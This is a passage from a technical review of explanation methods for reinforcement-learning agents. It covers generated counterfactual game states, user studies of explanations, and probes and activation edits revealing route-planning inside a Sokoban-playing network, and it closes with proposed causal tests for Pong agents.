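2. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers. Its training penalises it if another network can predict the agent's action from them, so they should describe only the parts of the scene that do not affect the choice.
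3. A generator learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities.
4. To make an altered state, a search adjusts a compressed version of the agent's internal numbers until the desired action becomes likely. The generator then draws a frame from the new action probabilities and the original 16 numbers.

The search in the last step minimises

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | w))

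where w₀ is the compressed version of the agent's internal numbers, w is the adjusted version and a′ is the desired action. The first term keeps w close to w₀, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable. In one Seaquest example, a new enemy appears on the left in the altered frame, and the submarine is supposed to turn around and fire. Another example shows two submarines, which the game does not allow.

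The search adjusts the internal numbers to make a′ likely, and the generator then produces the picture. However, the training does not directly require the agent to choose a′ when it receives that picture.

GANterfactual-RL tackles this by treating the task as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. The frames in which the agent goes left form one group, those in which it goes right form another, and so on. A generator G receives a frame s and a desired action a′, and learns to minimise

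L = L_real + λ₁L_action + λ₂L_back

L_real is high if a second network can tell the generated frame from a real one. L_action is high if that network does not assign the generated frame to a′. L_back is the average size of s − G(G(s, a′), a), the difference between the original frame and a version translated to a′ and back to the original action a. L_back discourages unnecessary changes but permits a large change if the generator can reverse it.

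The second network learns to predict the agent's actions, so it is a kind of surrogate. The generator can satisfy this network without changing what the agent does. Huber and colleagues therefore gave the finished pictures to the agents and recorded how often they chose the desired action, in percent:

| Agent | Olson's method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, normal reward | 28 | 59 |
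| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 20 | 49 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for survival | 20 | 46 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18 | 70 |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its own cannon | 17 | 53 |

The agents had five actions in Ms. Pac-Man and six in Space Invaders, so random choices would have matched the desired action 20 and 17 percent of the time. Most results for Olson's method were close to those rates. GANterfactual-RL did much better, partly because the team removed duplicate frames from its training data and balanced the actions. Without these steps, its success rate for the first agent fell from 59 to 45 percent.

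Even when the agent switches actions, the reason may be hard to see. In Ms. Pac-Man, GANterfactual-RL changed between 27 and 55 percent of the pixel values. Most of these changes must have been tiny, since the average change was at most 0.5 percent of the brightness range. A viewer may notice a missing ghost while the network responds to faint changes elsewhere. In Space Invaders, the method changed only 3 to 4 percent of the values.

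The method also leaves out motion. The agents normally receive four successive frames, but GANterfactual-RL produces only one, which the researchers copied four times as the agent's input. The altered state therefore cannot show whether a Pong agent uses the ball's speed, and the missing motion could itself change the agent's action. Giving the agent four copies of the original frame would show how often that happens.

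### Searching the game itself

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, look for states that the agent could reach by playing on from the present one. Two frames can look almost the same although many moves separate them, so RACCER measures closeness in moves instead of pixels. It builds a tree of possible continuations and scores each sequence of actions A by

L = R + F + S

R is the number of moves divided by the maximum allowed. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose all these moves itself. S is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses the desired action at the end. The program estimates that last probability by running the sequence ten times, since chance affects these games. With a limit of 20 moves, a three-move sequence has R = 0.15. If the agent would choose the moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, F is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. If the desired action follows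 in eight of the ten runs, S is 0.2 and the total is 0.99. RACCER discards states in which the agent does not choose the desired action, then returns the remaining state with the lowest total.

The agent therefore chooses the desired action in every state RACCER returns, which it fails to do in many generated pictures, but sometimes RACCER returns nothing. Gajcin and Dusparic tested it on two small grid games. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon and may need to chop down trees or walls in the way. In the other, it has to cross a partly frozen lake. RACCER found a state in 75 and 81 percent of cases. Many of the failures involved actions that a well-trained agent would never take in the game, such as going left when the dragon is at the right edge. GANterfactual-RL always produced a state, but the agent chose the desired action in only 58 and 46 percent of them.

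Using only reachable states makes it harder to identify what causes an agent's decision. In Pong, almost every state that RACCER could reach would keep the enemy paddle level with the ball, so these states would not show whether the agent follows the paddle or the ball. The generative methods have a similar limit, because they learn from ordinary play and their training favours realistic frames.

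RACCER also assumes that a state a few moves away makes a good explanation, while the generative methods are designed to change the picture only slightly. People may not prefer explanations that are close in either sense. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found in a pilot study with 20 people that participants preferred the closest explanation in only 64 percent of cases, though the study tested explanations of classifiers, not agents.

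### Which objects matter to this agent?

Early user studies tested whether people could spot an agent with an obvious fault. When Greydanus and colleagues showed people videos of their Breakout agents, 68 percent thought the agent trained with hint pixels was attending mainly to the ball. After the same people saw the videos with relevance maps, 68 percent said it was attending mainly to the hint pixels.

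Olson's team later used altered states to test whether people could recognise a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own cannon. According to Huber and colleagues, the pictures helped people tell it from a normal agent. They point out that this task requires only that the cannon stays the same in every altered picture while other objects change. The pictures don't have to change the agent's action, and in tests by Huber's team, Olson's method rarely changed it for either agent. An earlier study by Olson's team, with 30 people who were not experts in machine learning, also suggested that altered states improved participants' understanding.

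Identifying a strategy is harder. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed 133 people short clips of three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. Some people saw typical moments, and others saw important ones, meaning those with a large gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, much like the states that VIPER favours. Half of each group also saw relevance maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. The participants selected the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose which of two agents they would want to play for them.

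Showing people important moments significantly improved their choice of objects. Adding maps made no significant difference on any task, though two weak trends favoured them. People who saw maps with the important moments wrote somewhat better descriptions, and people who saw maps with typical moments chose somewhat better agents. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers, and one wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant."

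The GANterfactual-RL study used a similar task, with five important states for each of three agents. Participants could select up to two objects per agent, and earned a point if they selected the one that the agent's reward emphasised and no wrong one. The 30 people who saw no altered states averaged 0.8 points out of 3, and the 23 who saw GANterfactual-RL's states averaged 1.65, a significant difference (p = 0.001). But the second group was no better at choosing which agent would score more or survive longer, and no more satisfied with what they had seen. Some complained about visual artefacts.

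The difference in scores may partly reflect who remained in the study. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group but nobody from the group without explanations. One reason was not looking at any of the altered states, which could only apply to people who had been offered them. The participants who remained in the GANterfactual-RL group may therefore have been more careful on average.

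Explanations based on rewards may work as well as altered states, or better. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) studied agents that predict a separate return for each source of reward, such as pills or ghosts. Huber and colleagues report that its participants earned 60 percent of the possible points, compared with 37 percent for people who saw relevance maps in the earlier study. The score of 1.65 amounts to 55 percent. The methods can't be ranked from these figures because the agents and scoring differed. Reward decomposition also can't be used on an agent already trained in the usual way.

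### Predicting the next move and finding a mistake

To test RACCER, Gajcin and Dusparic asked 121 people to predict agents' actions in the dragon game. For each of two agents, participants first saw ten states, each with the agent's action and two altered states, and then predicted its action in ten new states without explanations. Participants shown RACCER's altered states were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for those shown GANterfactual-RL's (p = 0.0185). Every participant saw one kind of altered state or the other, so the study cannot show whether either was better than just watching the agent. When asked to choose the agent that suited a given preference, participants were right in 53 and 59 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

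An explanation can also vary the agent's actions instead of its state. Saulières found six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an alternative one. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* presents COViz, a related method that Amir helped develop. COViz shows the outcome of the agent's action beside that of another action.

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) starts from a failure, such as a car crash on a simulated highway, and searches for a similar sequence of actions that would have prevented it. An evolutionary algorithm creates many variants of the last five actions and keeps those that avoid the crash. Among these, it favours those with few, small and recent changes that would also work if the other cars behaved differently. It found a sequence that avoided the crash in 89 percent of cases.

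Sixty people then studied ten crashes. One group saw ACTER's explanations, and the other saw only which action to change, not what to do instead. On nine new crashes, both groups identified the faulty action about 42 percent of the time. The ACTER group named a correction that worked in 17 percent of cases, and the other group did so in 18.5 percent. The ACTER group rated its explanations as more useful and was more confident that it understood the agent. The study gives no sign that the extra detail helped non-experts, but it does not show that ACTER's explanations are worthless, because both groups saw much of the same information.

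ACTER's sequences also don't explain the agent's policy. They can show that slowing down would have prevented the crash, but not why the agent kept its speed.

### A picture of what the agent expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect. The agent has a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the present state and action. The researchers trained a second network on the same experience in reverse order, so that it predicts the state before an action. If a user thinks the agent should have picked up an object, the first model predicts the result, and the reverse model generates the state that should have come before that action.

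Seventy people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a small grid world after the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. They had to identify the object and what had happened to it from 16 combinations. The 37 people who saw the reverse model's pictures were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the 33 who saw only the video and snapshots. The gap was widest when an essential object had been moved, with 86 percent right compared with 33 percent. The pictures also increased satisfaction and trust, and reduced reported mental effort.

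However, the researchers had deliberately trained the agents in rooms that never changed. The reverse model learned from the same rooms, so its pictures would tend to show the original layout, and participants could find the altered object by comparing those pictures with the altered room. Including a group that saw an ordinary picture of the original room would have tested whether the model helped more than such a picture.

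The pictures also need not show states in which the agent would act as the user wanted. If the reverse model learns its training data perfectly, it favours an earlier state s in proportion to

d(s) × π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

Here d(s) is how often s occurred in the recorded play, π(a | s) is how often the agent chose a there, and the last factor is the chance that a led from s to s′. Suppose a is equally likely to lead to s′ from two states. The first makes up 90 percent of visits, and the agent chooses a there 20 percent of the time. The second makes up 10 percent of visits, and the agent chooses a there 90 percent of the time. The products are 0.18 and 0.09, so the model gives more weight to the first state, even though the agent usually chooses a different action there. Singh and colleagues' four hypotheses were all about the participants, and none was about whether the agent would choose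 the desired action in the drawn state.

### Naming an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of explanation in a study of 100 people. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. Participants saw a game state with an explanation and had to choose which of the four goals the agent had. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

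| Explanation | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from the agent's training | 53.0 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7 |
| Relevance map made with SARFA | 22.5 |

With the relevance maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people thought the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about maps, but only 24 percent of those were correct. They also rated the sentence naming the next action almost as easy to understand as the video, although it was far less useful for this task.

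The comparison gives an advantage to explanations that show the future, because a goal becomes clearer over many moves and SARFA explains only one. The two most successful methods also came from Towers's own earlier work. Still, SARFA's maps misled people about these agents' goals, even though they did well in the chess study by Puri and colleagues.

### What success with users shows

The GANterfactual-RL study had a third group, 28 people who saw altered states made with Olson's method. The researchers expected these states to mislead people, since they rarely changed the agents' actions. Instead, this group averaged 1.18 points, versus 0.8 for people who saw no altered states. The test for harm gave p = 0.953, so a test for benefit would have given about 0.05. The researchers had not planned a test for benefit, and the result is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that pictures can help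 people guess an agent's goal by drawing attention to certain objects, even if the changes shown would not alter its decision.

An explanation can also be true without helping people. RACCER's states change the agent's action, and ACTER's sequences prevent the crash in the simulator, but people who saw them did not choose better agents or diagnose failures better than the comparison groups. A true explanation may be too hard to use, or may answer a different question from the one participants were asked.

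Users' success at a task therefore shows that they learned something useful for it from the explanation, such as which reward an agent was trained on. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, this success is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. None of these studies asked people to predict what an agent would do after a change that separated two cues, such as the ball and the enemy paddle in Pong. Even if they had, a correct prediction would be evidence about the person's understanding, and researchers could only tell which cue the agent used by observing its response to the change.

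## Can the way objects are combined be found inside the network?

Researchers use probes to read a network's internal activity and interventions to change it. This lets them study how the network calculates its actions, and not just how it responds to altered states. In a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they have traced much of how the network turns the positions of boxes, targets and walls into a route. This took a lot of manual work, and both the network and the game are unusually well suited to this kind of analysis.

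### Reading the activity and changing it

A probe is a small model that predicts a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. Most probes are linear. If g is a list of activity values, the probe computes a score for each possible answer k,

score(k) = wₖ · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the probe's weights wₖ to recorded games and test the probe on new ones, without changing the network.

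A successful probe may be relying on something other than the property it is meant to detect. In Pong, for example, a probe trained on normal games could predict the ball's height from activity that encodes only the enemy paddle.

A network may also hold information it does not use. Suppose it stores the ball's height b and the enemy's height e as two internal numbers, and computes the score for "up" as 0 × b + 1 × e. A probe can read b perfectly, but b has no effect on the action.

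An activation intervention can reveal this by changing numbers inside the network while it runs, without changing the input. Here, changing e would affect the score for "up", but changing b would not. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) call a plan "causally represented" only if a simple model can read it from the network's activity and changing that activity changes the agent's later actions to match.

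### The Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A good player has to consider boxes, targets and walls together, often many moves ahead.

Guez and colleagues introduced the network in 2019 and called it DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. The version in the later studies has three convolutional layers with memory, and it runs all three layers three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. Every layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the board and carries them over to the next tick. These numbers form 32 grids, called channels, each the size of the board. The filters cover 3 by 3 squares, so information travels mainly between neighboring squares.

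The network learns only from reward, and nobody programs it to predict what its moves will lead to. But it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps, called thinking steps, before its first move. This suggested that the network was planning.

### A plan written across the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that such a network would keep track of two things for each square:

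- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the game, and from which direction it will do so next
- whether the agent will push a box off the square later, and in which direction the next such box will go

Each has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers come from what the agent goes on to do, so the probe has to predict the agent's behaviour, including its mistakes.

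The team's smallest probes receive only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, so they have 5 × 32 = 160 weights. The team trained them on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. These probes did far better than baseline probes that received the contents of the same square on the board. A linear probe cannot compute a route around distant walls from a single square, so the network must have done most of that computation already. Adding the activity at the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores its information about a square at that square's own position.

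When the team drew the answers for all squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. With each tick, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once. In one level, the arrows at first showed a route down a corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, they showed a longer route that avoided this.

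The team also altered levels during play. When a wall appeared across a planned route, the arrows changed to a different route. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the arrows changed in only three of the five printed examples. The team designed all these levels to make the plans easy to see.

Two larger tests support the idea that the network builds its routes step by step. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 extra ticks, averaged over 1,000 games. The second test used levels in which pushing the nearest box straight onto a target would block a corridor with another box at its end. The agent needed more thinking steps to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor was longer, from none for two squares to three for 14 squares. This fits a route that grows backward from the far end of the corridor.

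### Sending the agent the long way round

To find out whether the agent acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights to the activity at chosen squares:

g′ = g + wₖ

Adding the probe's weights for answer k at a square raises the probe's score for that answer there. The researchers built levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and others in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. They added the "never" weights to the squares of the short route at every step, and the weights for one direction at the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way.

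Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and mirroring 25 designs. For comparison, the team repeated the interventions with random weights of similar size. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Route and weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
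| Box's route, random weights | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The intervention gives a direction only for the start of the long route, so the network has to compute the rest. This is good evidence that the activity acts as part of a plan and does not merely trigger the next move. But random weights also worked about 30 percent of the time in most cases, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to turn the agent away from it. For the agent's path, success rates varied widely across the five sets of random weights, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points. The interventions on the agent's path were much less successful without the "never" weights, so they may work largely by making the short path seem closed.

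Interventions could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, the agent always blocked a corridor unless it had time to think. Adding the weights for the correct direction at one or two squares let it solve levels it otherwise failed. However, in layer 2 the weights for the box's direction did no better than random ones.

### Tests on standard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues worked at the same time on their own trained copy of the network. They objected that the handcrafted levels were toys and tested their interventions on about 24,000 data points from the hardest set of standard levels. They also used a more precise edit, which changes the activity h only as much as necessary to raise the probe's score to a chosen value α:

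h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

where p is the probe's list of weights. If the score p · h is 5 and α is 30, the edit raises it to exactly 30. If the score is already 40, nothing changes. The edit also sets the scores of the other directions to zero.

The table shows how well the probes predicted (F1 score) and how often an intervention changed the agent's behaviour as intended, both in percent. For the two direction probes, the best-case column counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. It excludes pushes that would immediately get a box stuck.

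| What the probe reads | F1 score | Intervention, average | Intervention, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target gets a box next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

A probe can easily read which box will move next from the network's activity, but editing the activity to change that reading hardly affects what the agent does. The network may not use this information in the form the probe reads, or the edit may have been too local. The team changed the activity only at the square of the box, target or agent concerned, and points out that the rest of the board still held contradictory information. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use the information.

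Interventions on the agent's own path succeeded in over 90 percent of cases for Bush and colleagues and 7 percent for Taufeeque and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Bush and colleagues edited a whole path in levels with two workable options, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited single moves in hard levels, where most alternatives are bad. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a simple level with two equally good paths, they could also steer the agent onto either one.

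Both teams found that the network stores the future directions of the boxes, that changing this information changes the agent's behaviour, and that the stored plan improves with thinking time. The findings are not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both papers.

The teams disagreed about whether the network searches, meaning that it compares several plans and picks the best. Bush and colleagues thought it did, but Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it did not, because they could not find a stored value for each plan. One probe predicted the network's estimate of the return almost perfectly, but they suspected it was just counting the squares the agent would step on.

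### How the network builds a route

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in the network's weights. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many hold parts of a route directly, so one can read those parts without a probe.

| Type of channel | Number | What a strong value at a square means |
|---|---|---|
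| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box from there in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will move from there in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The team calls the first three types path channels. Erasing what all 59 path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 58 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41 percent. The path channels therefore hold most of the stored plan.

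A route starts from the objects. Filters that respond to boxes and targets place the first values in the path channels, beside each target and at each box. Other filters, which the team calls plan-extension kernels, then lengthen the route in both directions. For a channel R that means "push right", a simplified version of the update at square x is

R′(x) = R(x) + ½R(x − 1) + ½R(x + 1) − stop(x)

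The ½ values are made up for illustration, and the real network also passes the sums through several gates. Suppose a box is at square 2 of a row and the target is at square 5, so the agent has to push it right from squares 2, 3 and 4. At first, R is 1 at squares 2 and 4 and 0 elsewhere. After one update, square 3 gets ½ from each side and reaches 1, which completes the route. Squares 1 and 5 would also get ½ each, but the stop signals there cancel it.

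Walls also produce negative values, and the same kernels carry these back along a route that has reached a dead end. This weakens the route square by square until another can replace it. To test this, the team found 512 levels in which a route had weakened next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This stopped the weakening in 85 percent of cases for channels that hold distant plans and 49 percent for channels that hold imminent ones.

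If two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains. In one level, a box could go either right then down, or down then right. Both routes appeared at first, but within two steps only the slightly stronger one was left. When the team set the connections between the two channels to zero, both routes remained.

Two boxes may also need to cross the same square at different times. If the agent has to push one box to the right and later push another down, a long-term channel holds "down" until the first push is over, then passes the value to a short-term channel.

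### What the mechanism explains

To combine a box and a target, the Sokoban network extends a route from each through neighbouring squares, and walls block the routes. It does not seem to subtract one position from the other, as a SCoBots relation does. A relevance map that highlighted the box, the target and the walls would not show how the network builds these routes. An arrow from a probe would not show it either, because it gives only the finished direction at a square.

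The mechanism also predicts that the agent will take whichever route connects first, which many people would not guess from watching it. Short routes usually connect first, so the agent usually takes the shortest route, and a readable surrogate might contain the rule "choose the shortest route". Taufeeque and colleagues tested the prediction by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The test used a single level and an artificial starting memory, but it separates two explanations that predict the same choice in almost all normal play.

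Direct edits to the channels also redirected the agent. Over 10,000 recorded steps, edits to box-movement channels produced a chosen alternative action 86 percent of the time, and edits to agent-movement channels did so 53 percent of the time. The paper compares these with 82.5 and 20.7 percent for probes and concludes that probes also pick up channels that only correlate with the plan. However, the probe figures are identical to the best-case results from 2024, so the two sets of figures may come from different levels. The difference for boxes is also small. Edits to the next-action channels worked about 99 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning because those channels feed directly into the choice of action.

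The account, described as partial reverse-engineering, is incomplete. It does not explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also switch the plan for no apparent reason. When the team tried to predict the channels' values from objects and future moves, the correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels and about 0.5 for agent-movement and combined channels. These are low estimates because the method was simple and linear, but the labels clearly leave out some of what the channels do.

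### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

An earlier paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), showed that researchers can redirect an agent without knowing how its network combines objects. It examined a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to that corner.

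About halfway through the network, the team found 11 of 128 channels whose activity followed the cheese's position. They replaced this activity with activity recorded in another maze and checked the most likely action at the square where the two routes divide. The action changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. It still changed in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels probably carry other information too. This test has the advantage that each set of replacement values comes from a real maze, although the combination with the rest of the network's activity may still be unusual.

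The team also changed a single number, out of 32,768 at that stage, to suggest cheese at a chosen place. The agent often, but not always, went there. The action probabilities along the direct path to each target square averaged 0.647 when the team edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also respond to it.

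Mini and colleagues found signs that the agent's choice depended on spatial relations. Three distances, two of them between the cheese and the square where the routes divide, predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that the agent would reach it was 71.4 percent accurate. The 11 channels show where the network stores the cheese's position, but not how later layers compare it with the agent's position or weigh the cheese against the corner.

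### The work behind the explanation

Each of these studies relied on people who already understood the game. Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts to probe for, and a wrong guess could have missed the plan. The 2025 team had to examine every channel and correct for many of them being shifted a square or two from the board. They later automated part of the labelling to check four more copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, and found similar path channels and extension kernels in all four. But on the original network, the automatic labels for box and agent channels matched the manual ones with an F1 score of only 74 percent.

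AI systems may take over some of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of six AI agents the trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans, but withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.3 of the 11 main findings. They did best at probing, had more trouble with interventions, and missed that routes grow from both ends. Chung also co-wrote the original study. The agents had no internet access, but the study appeared in 2025, so the language models behind them may have learned about it in training.

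The Sokoban network is also unusually easy to inspect because its memory keeps the layout of the board, so a researcher can find the numbers that describe a given square. The fully connected layer of the standard Atari network has no such spatial layout, so there is no reason to expect a readable map of relations there.

### Larger and less tidy agents

Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a plan for the boxes in Sokoban can also be read from a ResNet, a convolutional network without memory, with an F1 score of 84.5 percent. The ResNet has to recompute the plan at every step, so the plan does not improve with time. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. They also cite Jenner and colleagues, who found signs of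 look-ahead in a chess network.

Knowing the mechanism also helped with bigger Sokoban levels. The original network fails on long zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares because its routes fade as they grow. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the routes by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25. Stronger changes were unreliable. According to the 2025 paper's main text, a factor of 1.4 solved a 40 by 40 level, but according to its appendix, the factor was 1.2, and a plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4.

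A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, as tests on much larger networks show. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied three language models with 7 to 32 billion weights as they navigated a 5 by 5 grid with hidden obstacles. A probe ranked the possible moves by their distance to the goal on the part of the map revealed so far. In 34 to 58 percent of states, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The opposite happened in less than 2 percent.

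Luo and colleagues conclude that the models can represent which action is better without acting on it. However, the probe may have combined pieces of the map into a ranking that the models never computed. It learned from the correct distances, and the team could read the map from the models' activity with very high accuracy.

Shifting the models' activity along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on their choices. The team then recorded how the activity changed when a grid cell was blocked instead of free, and used those changes to guide the edits. These edits influenced the choices more reliably, particularly in later layers. The best direction for reading information from a network can therefore differ from the direction that changes what the network does.

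This kind of analysis has barely begun for language-model agents in realistic settings. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), which studies agents that use web pages, describes earlier work on such agents' internal mechanisms as limited to toy environments or static settings.

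## What evidence would show that an explanation names the real causes?

If an agent moved up because the ball was above its paddle, it should act differently when researchers move the ball below the paddle. One such test is seldom enough, because several explanations may predict the same result, and an unusual frame may change the agent's action for unrelated reasons. The table lists five kinds of test.

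| Test | What the researcher does | What a negative result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Changes the named cue and keeps everything else the same | That the action needed this cue in this state |
| Sufficiency | Keeps the named cue and changes everything else | That this cue was enough to produce the action |
| Prediction | Uses the explanation to predict actions in new, altered states | That the explanation describes the policy in those states |
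| Known rule | Applies the explanation method to an agent whose rule the researcher already knows | That the method reliably finds rules of this kind |
| Internal match | Swaps activity between two runs of the network | That the chosen part of the network holds the proposed quantity |

### Necessary and sufficient cues

The agent in the earlier example opens a door only if it has a key and is standing at the door. Taking away the key stops it, so the key is necessary, but the key is not sufficient, because the agent also has to be at the door. For the agent that jumps if there is a pit or an enemy ahead, a pit alone is sufficient. But when both are present, removing the pit doesn't stop the agent from jumping, so the pit is not necessary. A researcher who tested only for necessity or only for sufficiency would misjudge one of these agents.

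For language software, DeYoung and colleagues turned the two tests into scores in 2020. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them as

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here x is the full input, R is the set of words that the explanation names, and s is the probability the model gives to its original answer. Suppose s is 0.9 for the full text, 0.3 without the named words and 0.8 with those words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness but low sufficiency, because sufficiency measures how much the probability drops when only the named words remain. The insertion test for relevance maps also tests sufficiency.

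In Pong, the ball has to be somewhere, so moving it makes more sense than deleting it. A researcher can do this by editing the game state, as Atrey and colleagues did in Breakout and Amidar. To test whether the distance between ball and paddle is sufficient, the researcher keeps it fixed by moving both objects together, and varies the enemy and the score display.

### A two-by-two test for Pong

Suppose the ball is approaching the agent, whose paddle is near the middle of the screen. A researcher independently places the ball and the enemy's paddle, each either above or below the agent's paddle, which gives four cases.

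| Ball | Enemy | Policy that follows the ball | Policy that follows the enemy | Rough share of ordinary play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Above | up | up | 49% |
| Above | Below | up | down | 1% |
| Below | Above | down | up | 1% |
| Below | Below | down | down | 49% |

The shares are estimates based on the 0.996 correlation that Delfosse and colleagues measured between the ball's height and the enemy's. If both heights follow a bell curve and the agent's paddle stays at the average height, the ball and the enemy are on opposite sides of the paddle in arccos(0.996)/π of all frames, or about 3 percent. A skilled agent keeps its paddle near the ball, which could make such frames more common. But the three heights would then differ by only a few pixels, and a wrong move would do little harm. Ordinary play therefore provides almost no useful examples of the two middle rows.

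JAXtari, the rewritten set of Atari games, makes it easy to create these cases by editing the game state. Delfosse and colleagues designed it so that researchers can move an object after every step, and doing this to the enemy would stop it from returning to the ball. The researcher should hold the enemy in its new place for all four frames that the agent receives, because otherwise it would appear to jump, which never happens in normal play. The agent would also have to be trained in JAXtari, since policies trained on the original games do not transfer to it directly.

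The researcher then records how often the agent moves up in each case. Let p₁₀ be this share when the ball is above the agent's paddle and the enemy is below it, and so on for the other cases. The average effects of the two cues are

ball effect = ½[(p₁₁ − p₀₁) + (p₁₀ − p₀₀)]

enemy effect = ½[(p₁₁ − p₁₀) + (p₀₁ − p₀₀)]

If a policy follows the ball, the ball's effect is 1 and the enemy's is 0, and these values are reversed if it follows the enemy. Suppose instead that the agent always moves up when both are above it, never when both are below, and half the time when one is above and the other below. Both effects are then ½. The agent might give the two cues equal weight, or it might follow the ball in normal play and move at random when the ball and the enemy are far apart.

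### Reliance or confusion?

A fall in the game score is ambiguous in the same way. An agent that follows the enemy would lose to an enemy that stands still, but so would an agent that is disturbed by any strange frame. The direction of each move is more informative. As a further control to separate the two explanations, the researcher can fix the ball at height 80 and the enemy at height 50, with the ball travelling horizontally, and move only the agent's paddle.

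| Agent's paddle | Follows the ball | Follows the enemy | Aims halfway between them | Moves at random when they are far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | up | up | up | either |
| 60 | up | down | up | either |
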